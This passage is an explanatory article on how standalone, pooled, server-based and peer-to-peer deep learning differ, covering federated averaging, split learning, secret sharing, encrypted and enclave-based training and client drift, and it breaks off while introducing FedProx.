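# Standalone, Centralized, Distributed and Decentralized Deep Learning: How They Work and What They Trade Off

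## What are the four frameworks, and who holds what in each?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples. It needs many examples, preferably varied ones, and these often belong to different owners. For instance, hospitals hold scans, banks hold transaction records, and phone users hold the text they type. In standalone deep learning, each owner trains a network alone. In centralized deep learning, the owners give all their data to one operator, who trains a network on it. In distributed deep learning, the owners keep their data and exchange only the results of training through a central server. Decentralized deep learning works the same way, except that the owners exchange results directly with one another. These are the usual names, but researchers use "centralized", "distributed" and "decentralized" in several conflicting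 senses.

In this invented example, three hospitals want a network that can tell whether a scan shows a tumour. Hospital A holds 200 scans, hospital B 300 and hospital C 500, each labelled by a radiologist. Each hospital is a party, meaning it owns training data and may join a collaboration.

### Training basics

A neural network is a stack of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer gives the answer, here a probability of a tumour. The weights are the network's parameters, and even small networks have a great many. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri and Shmatikov, 2015) tested an early scheme for joint training on networks that only had to read single digits, and these had between about 105,000 and 402,000 parameters. Two hospitals that use the same layers but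 arrive at different parameters have different models.

Training is a search for parameters that give the right answers. A loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label. The gradient of the loss tells, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, takes such steps on one small random batch of examples after another:

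wⱼ ← wⱼ − α · ∂Eᵢ/∂wⱼ

Here wⱼ is one parameter, Eᵢ is the loss on batch i, and α is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through all the training data, and training usually takes many epochs.

The main reason for the hospitals to collaborate is to improve generalization, which is a network's performance on data it was not trained on, such as scans of new patients. A network trained on 200 scans may overfit, meaning it matches the peculiarities of those scans and does badly on others. Shokri and Shmatikov give the example of a single clinic whose data are so homogeneous that its model is inaccurate anywhere else.

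Nothing in the update rule requires the scans to be in one place. Let nₖ be the number of scans at hospital k, N the total, and Fₖ(w) the average loss on hospital k's scans. The average loss over all the scans is then

F(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · Fₖ(w)

and *Federated Survival Analysis in Healthcare* (2026), a study of breast cancer data from several institutions, states the aim of joint training in this form. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Each hospital can therefore compute its own gradient at home, and somebody can add up the results with the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose that for one parameter the three gradients are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1. The joint gradient is 0.08 − 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.07, exactly what an operator with all 1,000 scans would have found. With a learning rate of 0.1, the joint model lowers the parameter by 0.007. Hospital A alone would have lowered it by 0.04, and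 hospital B alone would have raised it by 0.02. The match with pooled data is exact only if the hospitals combine their gradients at every step. Many practical methods let them take a number of local steps first, which saves communication and gives up the exact match.

Hospitals pull a parameter in different directions partly by chance and partly because their data differ in kind. If every hospital's scans look like random draws from one source, the data are IID (independent and identically distributed); if they differ from party to party, they are non-IID. In symbols, Pᵢ(x, y) is the probability that hospital i produces scan x with label y, and non-IID usually means that Pᵢ and Pⱼ differ for some pair of hospitals. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, list the ways in which this happens, and all of them have a hospital version:

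- The inputs differ, because hospital A has an old scanner with grainy images.
- The labels differ in frequency, because hospital C is a cancer centre and sees more tumours.
- The same diagnosis looks different, because hospital B treats much younger patients.
- The same image gets different labels, because radiologists at A and B disagree about what counts as a tumour.
- The amounts of data differ, as they do here.

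When radiologists at the two hospitals disagree, no single model can satisfy both, and Avent and colleagues think some form of personalized model may then be essential. They also note that most experiments create artificial non-IID data by splitting an ordinary dataset by label, whereas real data probably mix all these effects. This is a reason to be careful with results on "non-IID data" when the kind isn't specified.

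### The four-way classification

*Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) set out the four categories, and *How to Democratise and Protect AI* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2020) repeated them almost unchanged. In standalone training, each hospital trains a model on its own scans and exchanges nothing. In centralized (or pooled) training, the hospitals send their scans to one server, whose operator trains a single global model on all 1,000.

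In distributed training, each hospital keeps its own scans. It computes an update, which can be a set of gradients, the changed parameters or a whole local model, and sends it to a central server that combines the updates and returns the result. In federated learning, the most common form, the hospitals train locally for a while and the server averages what they send. Decentralized training has no central server, so the hospitals send updates to one another and each combines them itself.

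| | Standalone | Centralized | Distributed | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data lie | With each party | With the operator | With each party | With each party |
| Where the computation runs | At each party | At the operator | Training at the parties, combining at the server | Training and combining at the parties |
| Who holds a model | Each party, its own | The operator; the parties only if the operator provides it | The server and usually the parties | Each party; the models may or may not agree |
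| Who coordinates | Nobody | The operator | The server | The parties, under an agreed protocol |
| What crosses the network | Nothing | Raw data | Updates to the server, the combined model back | Updates between parties |

Shokri and Shmatikov used the names "Centralized SGD" and "Standalone SGD" before this classification existed, for the baselines against which they measured their own distributed scheme. Lyu and colleagues credit ModelChain for the decentralized category. ModelChain is built on a blockchain, a ledger that its users maintain jointly without a central authority. Lyu and colleagues object to servers because parties may not trust one and all work stops when it fails. Both of their papers propose a blockchain framework of their own, so these objections also support their design. The objections are fair, but a blockchain is only one way to address them. In the peer-to-peer methods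 that Avent and colleagues survey, each party averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours.

Lyu and colleagues also sort the four frameworks into overlapping groups. They call centralized and distributed training "server-based", and distributed and decentralized training "collaborative" because the parties themselves help improve the model. Distributed training therefore shares centralized training's weakness, dependence on a server, but lets the parties keep their own data.

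The entry for models under decentralized training is vague because not all such systems have a global model. The 2019 paper gives "depends" as the answer to whether they have one, while the 2020 paper gives yes for ModelChain and no for its own framework. Without a server, there is no master copy, only the parties' separate models. A designer can make these converge until they are practically the same, or let them differ on purpose, as Lyu and colleagues do to give better models to parties that contribute more.

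The information sent over the network also determines what a participant could learn about the others. Much of the research assumes that all participants are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to infer other parties' data from whatever they receive. Lyu and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the parties join to get better models than they could train alone, and that they are organizations with legal responsibilities, such as financial or biomedical institutions. The assumption is plausible for the three hospitals but less so for millions of anonymous phones, and it excludes by definition any party that sends false updates. An honest-but-curious participant can still do harm. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that such a server in Shokri and Shmatikov's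 scheme may learn local data even though no party sends any.

### Conflicting terms

In an older sense, "distributed" training is spread across many machines without separate owners. Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, wrote software for clusters of thousands of machines, aiming to train networks with billions of parameters on tens of thousands of processor cores. Shokri and Shmatikov note that such methods assume a single entity controls the training. Engineers in a data center can shuffle the examples and divide them evenly, and any machine may read any part of the dataset. In federated learning, each party's data stay where they are and no other party can read them. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two ways to spread the work of a central system: data parallelism, which gives each machine a share of the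 examples, and model parallelism, which gives each machine a part of the network. By the table above, both are centralized training on many machines.

The two senses of "distributed" have a common origin, which may explain why they are conflated. Lyu and colleagues credit distributed deep learning to Dean's group in their 2019 paper and to Shokri and Shmatikov in their 2020 paper. Dean's group is the better attribution for the technique of sending updates to a common server, and Shokri and Shmatikov are the better one for its use among owners who will not share their data. Below, "distributed" refers to separate owners and a server unless otherwise noted.

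"Centralized" causes worse misunderstandings. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Martínez Beltrán, Quiles Pérez and colleagues, 2022) divides federated learning into centralized, semi-decentralized and decentralized forms, and *Centralized vs Decentralized Federated Learning* (Medjadji, Leduc and colleagues, 2026) compares the same three. In both papers, "centralized federated learning" means that a central server combines the models while the data stay with the parties, so it is distributed training as the table defines it. *Split and Aggregation Learning for Foundation Models Over Mobile Embodied AI Network* (2026) uses "centralized architecture", without the word "federated", for a system in which one node combines local models. A hospital lawyer who took "centralized" to mean pooled scans would be wrong about where the data are kept.

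"Decentralized" can describe either the data or the coordination. Avent and colleagues write that federated learning works under a central server "while keeping the training data decentralized", and they reserve "fully decentralized" for schemes without a server. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues report that serverless federated learning is also called "Distributed FL".

Even "collaborative" is used in opposite ways. Lyu and colleagues use it for the frameworks in which parties train models themselves. *Private and Secure Distributed Deep Learning* (Allaart, Amiri and colleagues, 2024) uses "collaborative learning" when clients send protected data to a server that trains one central model, and "distributed learning" when clients share model details instead. The name for standalone training varies least, and the main alternative is "local learning".

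### Four separate choices

The terms conflict because each combines several decisions: where the data are stored, where the computation runs, who ends up with a model, and who coordinates. The four frameworks are common combinations of these decisions, and a designer can choose others.

Split learning changes who holds the model. The designer cuts one network in two at a chosen layer, the cut layer. In the simplest version, which *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2020) describes for hospitals, training goes as follows:

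1. Each hospital runs its scans through the first layers and sends the outputs at the cut, the "smashed data", to the server.
2. The server runs the remaining layers, which are common to all the hospitals, and computes the loss. For this it needs the labels.
3. The server works out the gradients for its own layers and returns the gradient at the cut.
4. The hospital uses that gradient to adjust the first layers.

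In a U-shaped variant, which *LightSplit* (2026) uses, the hospital keeps the last layers as well as the first, so the labels also stay at the hospital. In both versions, the scans stay with the hospitals, the computation runs on both sides and the server coordinates. Nobody has a complete model, so reading a new scan takes both the hospital's layers and the server's. During training, the two sides exchange an output and a gradient for every batch, instead of an occasional update for the whole network.

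Allaart and colleagues classify split learning as distributed learning, which is the closest fit of the four frameworks. Some designs fit even more closely. In *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (2026), the server averages the hospitals' own layers, as in federated learning, except for an optional small component that each hospital keeps private. The smashed data can still reveal information about the scans, and in 2019 Avent and colleagues described formal privacy guarantees for split learning as an open problem.

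Semi-decentralized schemes change who coordinates. In the version that Martínez Beltrán and colleagues describe, one hospital at a time acts as the aggregator. The hospitals keep their data, train locally and send the aggregator their parameters. It combines them and then passes the role to another hospital, which it picks at random or for its computing power or connection, so there is no permanent centre. *Enhancing Scalability and Reliability in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning With Blockchain* (2023) uses the same name for a different structure, in which nearby parties form clusters, a randomly chosen head combines the models within each cluster, and the heads obtain one another's models.

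Sources describe Swarm Learning, a system for medical institutions, in different ways. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021), in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, present it as completely decentralized because it has no dedicated server and its members elect a leader as they go. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, a technical and legal primer, says it still uses a central server, which the members elect and which changes during training. Both descriptions are accurate. The first is more useful for determining who holds lasting power over the collaboration, and the second for determining which machine could currently look at the updates.

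*SoK* (2026), an overview of cryptographic protection for joint training, treats peer-to-peer learning as the case in which the clients and the servers are the same machines. This removes the central machine but not necessarily the central authority. Someone still has to decide which network to train and with what settings, and find the fault when training fails. Avent and colleagues observe that a central organization may do all this even when the parties send every update directly to each other.

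Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, separates where data are held from who can access them. In 2019 Avent and colleagues, many of them at Google, defined federated learning partly by the condition that raw data stay with each party. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) proposed a new definition that drops this condition and instead requires that the parties control their data and the programs that use those data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes advantage of this change.

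A phone encrypts its raw training data and attaches a policy listing the only programs allowed to process the data. It uploads both after checking that the policy appears in a public log. A key service gives the decryption key only to the listed programs, which run in trusted execution environments. These are hardware enclosures that shield a computation from the machine's operator and can prove which code is running. Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the released model.

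The data and the computation are thus on the server side, as in centralized training, but the operator cannot read what the phones sent. This protection is only as good as the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted environments have known limitations. Still, the system pools data without showing them to the operator, which Lyu and colleagues assumed was not possible when they wrote that centralized training exposes every party's data to the server.

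## How does a party train alone, and how does pooled training work?

### Training alone

A party that trains alone runs stochastic gradient descent on its own records and stops when it is satisfied with the result, which may look better than it is. Shokri and Shmatikov tested this with handwritten digits. Their network had 140,106 parameters. It took in images of 32 by 32 pixels, passed them through two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and gave a score to each of the ten digits. Each party had 600 images, 1% of the dataset, or about 60 examples of each digit.

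That is more than 230 parameters for every image, so a great many settings of the parameters label all 600 images correctly with equally low loss. Some of these settings rely on the shape of a 7, while others rely on chance features of the sample. If most of a party's 60 sevens happen to lean to the right, the network can lower its loss by using the slant as a sign of a 7, and it will then misread upright ones. Such an accident is far less likely in a sample of 6,000 sevens. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as many images make it ten times smaller.

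The number of parameters is only part of the explanation. With all 60,000 images, the same network still has more than two parameters per image, yet it classified 98.10% of new digits correctly, compared with 88.32% when a party trained it alone.

A party can detect overfitting only by testing the network on examples it kept out of training. It can then stop training when accuracy on those examples no longer improves, or randomly disable neurons during training so that the network cannot depend on any single detail. But holding out examples leaves a small party with even less data to train on. If it has 600 images and sets aside 100, it loses a sixth of its training data.

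These remedies do not fix homogeneous data. Shokri and Shmatikov drew every party's images at random from one dataset, so their experiment measures the effect of having few examples, not of having examples of only one kind. Suppose a hospital has one scanner and mostly elderly patients. Its network may do well on held-out scans and still fail at every other hospital, because the held-out scans come from the same machine and similar patients. More scans from that hospital would not help much, since they would lack the same variety. Small hospitals may also be short of labels. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) point out in *No Peek* that these hospitals have fewer diagnostic images and may also have too few staff to make diagnoses.

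Today a lone party rarely has to start from random parameters, because it can adjust a small part of a public model already trained on a large general dataset. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with RoBERTa-large, a public language model, by training an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters. After training on 16 positive and 16 negative sentences, the model classified 86.7% of new sentences correctly. A small dataset is therefore less of a handicap than it was in 2015, at least where a suitable public model exists. However, the new sentences came from the same collection as the training examples, so the result does not show that tuning solves the problem of the hospital with one scanner.

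A party that trains alone gets a weaker model but keeps its independence. Its data stay on site, and nobody else even learns how many records it has. It chooses what the network should predict, can delete records whenever it likes, and can use the finished model without showing new cases to anyone. It also isn't delayed when another party's server breaks or sends an update late.

### Pooling the data

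In pooled training, the three hospitals from the earlier example first send their 1,000 scans and labels to the operator, who converts them to one format, with a single image size and one name for each diagnosis. The operator usually also rescales the pixel values. Shokri and Shmatikov, for instance, subtracted the average of the training data and divided by the standard deviation.

Next comes cleaning, where access to the raw scans is most valuable:

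- To find mislabeled records, the operator can train a preliminary network and list the scans on which it confidently contradicts the label. A radiologist then looks at those scans again. Some will be the network's mistakes and others will be typing errors.
- To remove duplicates, the operator can compare scans across hospitals. A patient whom hospital A referred to hospital C may appear in both collections. The two copies count double in the loss. If one lands in the training data and the other in the test data, the network also gets credit for recognizing a scan it has already seen.
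- To balance groups, the operator can count tumours by age, sex and hospital, and draw the rare combinations more often. If hospital C supplies most of the tumours, the network may learn to recognize C's scanner instead of the tumours. Drawing the same proportion of tumours from every hospital removes that shortcut.

Each hospital can check its own records for errors, but only somebody who sees all the records can make these comparisons directly.

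The operator then shuffles the scans, because each small batch has to stand in for the whole dataset. If B is a randomly drawn batch, F_B(w) the average loss on it and F(w) the average loss on all the scans, then

E[∇F_B(w)] = ∇F(w)

where E is the average over all the batches that the operator could draw. A random batch thus gives the right gradient on average. With 32 scans per batch, the expected numbers are 6.4 from hospital A, 9.6 from B and 16 from C. Any one batch will deviate from this, and the number from C will usually lie between 10 and 22, but the deviations tend to cancel over many steps.

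Without shuffling, the operator might feed in the scans in the order they arrived. The first six batches would then come entirely from hospital A and the last fifteen from C. Each hospital's batches would in turn adjust the parameters to fit its own data, and the network would finish the epoch fitted mainly to C's scans. Operators therefore usually reshuffle before every epoch. Otherwise, training is the same as for a party training alone, except that the batches are more varied and the operator can test the network on held-out scans from all three hospitals.

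### What pooling exposes

The operator now has a complete, readable copy of everybody's scans, and an attacker who breaks into that one store gets all of them. Shokri and Shmatikov also object that companies keep such data indefinitely, that the people concerned can neither delete them nor limit their use, and that courts and intelligence agencies can obtain them. Reuse is a risk because raw data contain more than the task requires. Someone may agree to let a photo be used for face recognition but not to let its background be used to work out where it was taken. Photos and recordings also capture bystanders' faces, licence plates and other people's voices.

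Some of this criticism applies more to the practices of large internet companies than to pooling itself. The three hospitals could require their operator to use the scans only for training and delete them afterward. But they would have to trust the operator to comply, and a contract would not prevent the scans from being stolen or subpoenaed. Many hospitals cannot pool their data at all because, as Vepakomma and colleagues note, patients' consent and privacy law often do not allow it.

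Lyu and colleagues concede that pooling has one privacy advantage: only the operator can misuse the data, whereas in distributed training any participant may try to learn about the others. The techniques below try to prevent misuse by the operator too, by training on data that the operator cannot read.

### Secret-shared data

Secret sharing splits every number into random pieces and gives them to different servers. Suppose the servers count modulo 100, so that 137 is the same as 37. To share the value 37, a hospital picks a random number, such as 82, for server 1 and sends 55 to server 2, because 82 + 55 = 137. Either piece alone could come from any value. If the hospital also shares 20, as 64 and 56, server 1 adds its two pieces to get 46 and server 2 adds its two to get 11. These add up to 57, the sum of the secrets, though neither server has seen 37 or 20. Real systems do the same with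 64-bit numbers.

Multiplying two secrets x and y is harder. In many systems, a dealer prepares random numbers a and b and their product c, and gives the servers shares of all three. The servers reveal to each other only d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and compute shares of the product from

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Each multiplication of secret values uses up one such set of random numbers and requires an exchange of messages between the servers. Comparisons, which many of a network's nonlinear functions need, require several exchanges. Training involves a huge number of both operations, so this traffic is a large part of the overhead.

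In 2015, Shokri and Shmatikov called applying such methods to deep learning an open problem. SecureML (2017) was an early solution. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes how data owners split their data into shares held by two servers, which run stochastic gradient descent without learning the data as long as they do not collude. The owners can then reveal the model or, as *Secure Machine Learning over Relational Data* (2021) explains, keep it in shares. The system worked only for simple networks, and *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (2020) notes that it did not cover the convolutional networks common in image recognition. Two organizations can also run the servers themselves, which *QUOTIENT* (2019) treats as a special case of this design. Lyu and colleagues classify SecureML as distributed training, but it is closer to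 pooling because the servers hold all the shares and do all the training.

Recent systems handle real medical data, at least on a small scale. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Magara, Havemann and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to detect a viral infection from measurements of blood cells. Hospitals would send shares of their data to two servers, with a third machine supplying the random numbers, and could then go offline. Twenty epochs took about 1,200 seconds, or 2,700 seconds when the researchers cut the network speed to a fifth. Accuracy was 0.727, against 0.721 for ordinary training, but this difference is not meaningful with only six test donors in each trial. On a leukaemia dataset, the protected version did worse, scoring 0.935 against a perfect score for ordinary training. The paper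 gives no running time for ordinary training, so the slowdown caused by the protection can't be calculated.

Training language models on secret shares is still very slow and requires a lot of network traffic. Xie and colleagues also trained their adapter this way, with one party owning the sentences and the other the adapter. Even over a fast local network, a single training step took about 60 seconds and 25.9 gigabytes of traffic per party. The full run of 150 steps on 32 short sentences took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes. Over a slower long-distance connection, it took 27.7 hours. Accuracy on four tasks was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. The protocol assumes that both parties follow the rules and that the dealer colludes with neither.

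*SecP-Tuning* (2025) tests candidate adjustments instead of computing gradients, which cut the time for one update over a slow connection from 7,286.6 seconds to 211.3. But Xie and colleagues' gradient-based method was 5.3 points more accurate on average and took less time overall because it needed fewer steps.

Part of the overhead remains even without a network connection. *Federated Inference* (2026) ran trained models on a single machine with CrypTen, the secret-sharing software on which Xie and colleagues built their system. The models took roughly 50 to 200 times as long to run as in ordinary software.

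The hospitals also lose some of the benefits of pooling. The servers can still shuffle the data by putting their shares in the same random order, but nobody can look at a suspicious scan and correct its label. The hospitals have to clean their data before they share it, and finding duplicates across hospitals requires another protocol.

### Encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, one server can add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the result. Using a single server removes the risk of two servers colluding. Vepakomma and colleagues note that a neural network uses only sums and products except in its activation functions, so designers replace those functions with polynomials. *ReBoot* (2025), for example, uses z² + z instead of the usual max(0, z).

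The main difficulty is that ciphertexts tolerate only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server must refresh them by a slow procedure called bootstrapping. *ReBoot* keeps the chains of multiplications short by giving each block of the network its own loss, so that gradients need not travel back through all the layers. In a test on handwritten digits, training on encrypted data gave exactly the same training accuracy as training on readable data. The remaining accuracy experiments used readable data because encryption was too slow.

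Encrypted training has since become faster. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, ran the *ReBoot* code on an ordinary processor and measured about 3.6 seconds per image. Mihara's own program made ten passes over 4,800 images of digits in 2,967 seconds on one graphics card, or about 0.06 seconds per image. These images were smaller than those in the *ReBoot* test, so the two times are not directly comparable. In a single run, the network reached 90.35% accuracy, against 90.41% without encryption. It had about 6,800 weights, a twentieth of the number in Shokri and Shmatikov's network.

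Mihara's design assumes a single trusted key owner, so if three hospitals used it, whoever had the key could decrypt everyone's scans. One solution is to divide the key, as in PriCell, which Magara and colleagues compared with their own system. In PriCell, the hospitals jointly control the encryption and each keeps its own data, so the data isn't really pooled. This protects a hospital even if all the others collude, but every hospital must stay online during training.

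### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, the kind of enclave that Gboard uses, avoids most of this arithmetic because the chip decrypts the data inside the protected area and trains on ordinary numbers. Before sending its scans, a hospital asks for an attestation, a report signed by the hardware, and uses it to check that the enclave is running the program the hospitals agreed on.

Confidential computing adds much less overhead than cryptography. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models of about 40 billion parameters on eight graphics processors, with and without the protection. The protection slowed training by 11 to 13%. The slowdown came entirely from encrypting traffic between the processors, and it rose to 24% with a less precise number format. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor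 in this field, but academic results are similar. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a performance loss of 4 to 8% on an earlier generation of chips, though for running language models rather than training them.

Neither figure measures whether the protection works, and Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume that it does. The hospitals have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the design. None of these methods prevents the finished model from revealing something about its training data. Magara and colleagues suggest addressing that separate problem with differential privacy.

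For large networks, secure hardware is currently the only one of these options with modest measured overhead. It also preserves more of the operator's advantages, because the program running inside it can compare raw scans across hospitals, remove duplicates and flag doubtful labels. A radiologist can check the flagged scans only if the hospitals allow the program to show them.

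## How do parties train together through a server?

### The parameter server

Three hospitals that cannot pool their scans can still train one network if a server keeps the current parameters and the hospitals send it updates. Dean and colleagues built such a parameter server in 2012, though their aim was speed inside one company. Their method, Downpour SGD, divides the training data into subsets and trains a copy of the network, called a replica, on each. For every small batch, a replica fetches the current parameters w from the server, computes the gradient g and sends it back. The server then applies

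w ← w − η·g

where η is the learning rate. The server itself can be spread over many machines. With ten of them, each stores and updates a tenth of the parameters.

The replicas do not wait for one another, so a slow or broken machine does not hold up the rest. By the time a gradient reaches the server, other replicas have usually changed the parameters, so the gradient is stale and gives the downhill direction for the old parameters. Dean and colleagues admitted that little theory showed this was safe for neural networks, but found it worked remarkably well. It helped to let one replica train alone for a while before starting the others, and to adapt each parameter's learning rate to the size of its past gradients.

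In their experiments, the replicas contacted the server after every batch, which is practical only on a fast internal network. Their speech recognition model had about 42 million parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, each replica had to download about 168 megabytes and upload the same amount for every batch.

### Selective SGD

Shokri and Shmatikov adapted the parameter server to separate owners in 2015. In their method, distributed selective SGD, each party has its own copy of the network, contacts the server once per epoch and uploads only some of its results. The parties first agree on the network's layers and on what it should predict. Each party then repeats five steps:

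1. It downloads a fraction θd of the parameters and overwrites its own values with them. The server counts how often parties have updated each parameter, giving recent updates more weight, and sends the parameters with the highest counts.
2. It trains for one epoch on its own data.
3. It subtracts the old value of every parameter from the new one. Shokri and Shmatikov call the result a gradient, but it is the total change over many small steps.
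4. It selects the fraction θu of these changes with the largest absolute values. Alternatively, it picks at random among the changes that exceed a threshold.
5. It clips each selected change to a range from −γ to γ and uploads it. The server adds it to the global parameter.

If γ is 0.001, a change of 0.004 becomes 0.001, while a change of −0.0003 stays as it is. Clipping limits what a single value can reveal. In one version of the method, the party also adds random noise before uploading.

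Parties can upload only some of their parameter changes because the update rule treats each parameter separately, so the server can apply some changes without the others. Some parameters also change far more than others in an epoch. In most of the experiments, parties downloaded all the parameters each time, which overwrote the small changes they had not uploaded.

Shokri and Shmatikov tried three schedules. In the round-robin schedule, the parties take turns in a fixed order, and each one downloads, trains and uploads before the next begins. If everyone exchanges all the parameters and no clipping takes effect, this is equivalent to passing one model from party to party. Round-robin gave the most accurate models, but the parties spend most of their time waiting. If an epoch takes a minute at each of 90 parties, a full round takes an hour and a half. The random-order schedule shuffles the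 order of the parties, and the server is locked during each party's turn. Its results were so similar to round-robin's that the paper omits them.

In the asynchronous schedule, parties don't wait for each other, so the global parameters may change while one party is training. Shokri and Shmatikov simulated this by giving each party a 50% chance of downloading parameters from the previous epoch. They argue that this randomness helps by keeping a party from overfitting to its own data. But the server adds the parties' changes instead of averaging them. If 90 parties start from the same parameters and each raises the same one by 0.001, the server raises it by 0.09. Small learning rates and clipping limit these jumps.

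The traffic is easy to calculate. With the digit network of 140,106 parameters and an upload fraction of 10%, each party sends 14,010 values of 32 bits, or about 56 kilobytes. For 90 parties, that is

90 × 14,010 × 32 bits ≈ 40.3 million bits ≈ 5.0 megabytes

per epoch. The 2015 paper prints 38.5 "Megabytes" for the same product. This appears to be a slip for megabits, since 40.3 million bits is 38.5 megabits if a megabit is 2²⁰ bits. The paper's figure of 385 for downloads has the same problem and should be about 50 megabytes. Neither figure includes the positions of the selected values, which the server needs in order to know which parameters to change. A position among 140,106 takes 18 bits, which would add 2.8 megabytes to the uploads.

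### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term "federated learning" and proposed what is still its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. They had phones in mind, which are often offline and may upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a random share of the parties and sends them the current global model w.
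2. Each selected party k starts from w and trains for E epochs on its own data, in batches of size B.
3. Each one returns its new parameters wₖ.
4. The server replaces the global model with the weighted average

w ← Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₖ

where nₖ is the number of examples at party k and n is the total for the selected parties. For the three hospitals, the weights are again 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

If each hospital takes only one step, on all its scans at once, this matches gradient descent on the pooled scans, as explained earlier. McMahan and colleagues call this case FedSGD and use it as their baseline.

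Taking more local steps per round reduces communication because a party uploads the same amount of data whether it has taken one step or 300. In one test, McMahan and colleagues divided the handwritten digits among 100 parties and selected ten per round. Their network had 1,663,370 parameters, so each upload was about 6.7 megabytes. With IID data, FedSGD needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy. FedAvg with five epochs and batches of ten needed 20 rounds, which cut the total uploads from about 42 gigabytes to 1.3.

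FedAvg also needed less computation than FedSGD in this test. Ten parties trained in each round. With FedSGD, each made one pass over its data per round, for a total of 6,260 passes in 626 rounds. With FedAvg, each made five passes per round, for a total of 1,000 passes in 20 rounds. FedAvg makes better use of each pass because it takes 60 small steps where FedSGD takes one large one.

Averaging parameters can also produce a bad model. When McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognize digits from different random starting points, the average was much worse than either network. One likely reason is that the networks learn similar features in different neurons, so averaging combines parameters that serve unrelated functions. When both networks started from the same random parameters, their average had a clearly lower loss on the full dataset than either one. FedAvg avoids the problem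 by giving all the selected parties the same model at the start of every round.

The savings were smaller when most parties had only two of the ten digits. FedSGD needed 483 rounds, while the same FedAvg setting needed 229. Another FedAvg setting, with five full-batch steps per round, took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as FedSGD. But uneven data do not always reduce the savings. On a text-prediction task in which each party had the lines of one Shakespeare character, the number of rounds fell from 3,906 to 41, perhaps because some characters have so many lines that long local training helps. Too much local training made FedAvg stall or diverge on this task, and McMahan and colleagues suggest reducing it late in training.

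### Client drift

Two parties and a single parameter are enough to show how local training can lead to the wrong model. Suppose that the parties have equal amounts of data and that their losses are

F₁(w) = ½(w − 0)²  and  F₂(w) = ½ · 9(w − 10)²

Party 1's loss is lowest at w = 0 and party 2's at w = 10, but party 2's loss rises nine times as steeply away from its minimum. The gradients are w and 9(w − 10). They cancel when 10w = 90, so the combined loss is lowest at w = 9.

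If each party takes one gradient step per round, the server's average approaches this value. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the averages are 4.5, 6.75, 7.875 and so on toward 9. If each party instead trains until it reaches its own minimum, party 1 returns 0, party 2 returns 10, and the average is 5. Every later round gives the same result. The average of the two losses is 62.5 at 5 and 22.5 at the optimum, 9.

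Between these extremes, the error grows with the number of local steps. These are the values at which the model settles with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Local steps per round | Final value of w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 8.39 |
| 5 | 7.09 |
| 10 | 6.06 |
| 20 | 5.32 |
| Until each party reaches its minimum | 5.00 |

Party 2 covers nine tenths of the distance to its minimum in the first step and barely moves after that. Party 1 keeps moving toward 0 with every step, so its influence on the average grows. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls this effect client drift and proves that it can slow FedAvg even if every party takes part in every round and computes exact gradients, as both parties do here. A lower learning rate helps, but each step then makes less progress. Ten steps at a rate of 0.01 would end at 8.65 instead of 6.06.

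In this example, the error comes from the difference in curvature between the two losses; their different minima alone would not cause it. If both losses had the same curvature, the joint optimum would be 5, and the average would settle there regardless of the number of local steps.

### Corrections

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, holds the parties back. Each party minimizes its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from the global model wₜ:

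Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w − wₜ‖²

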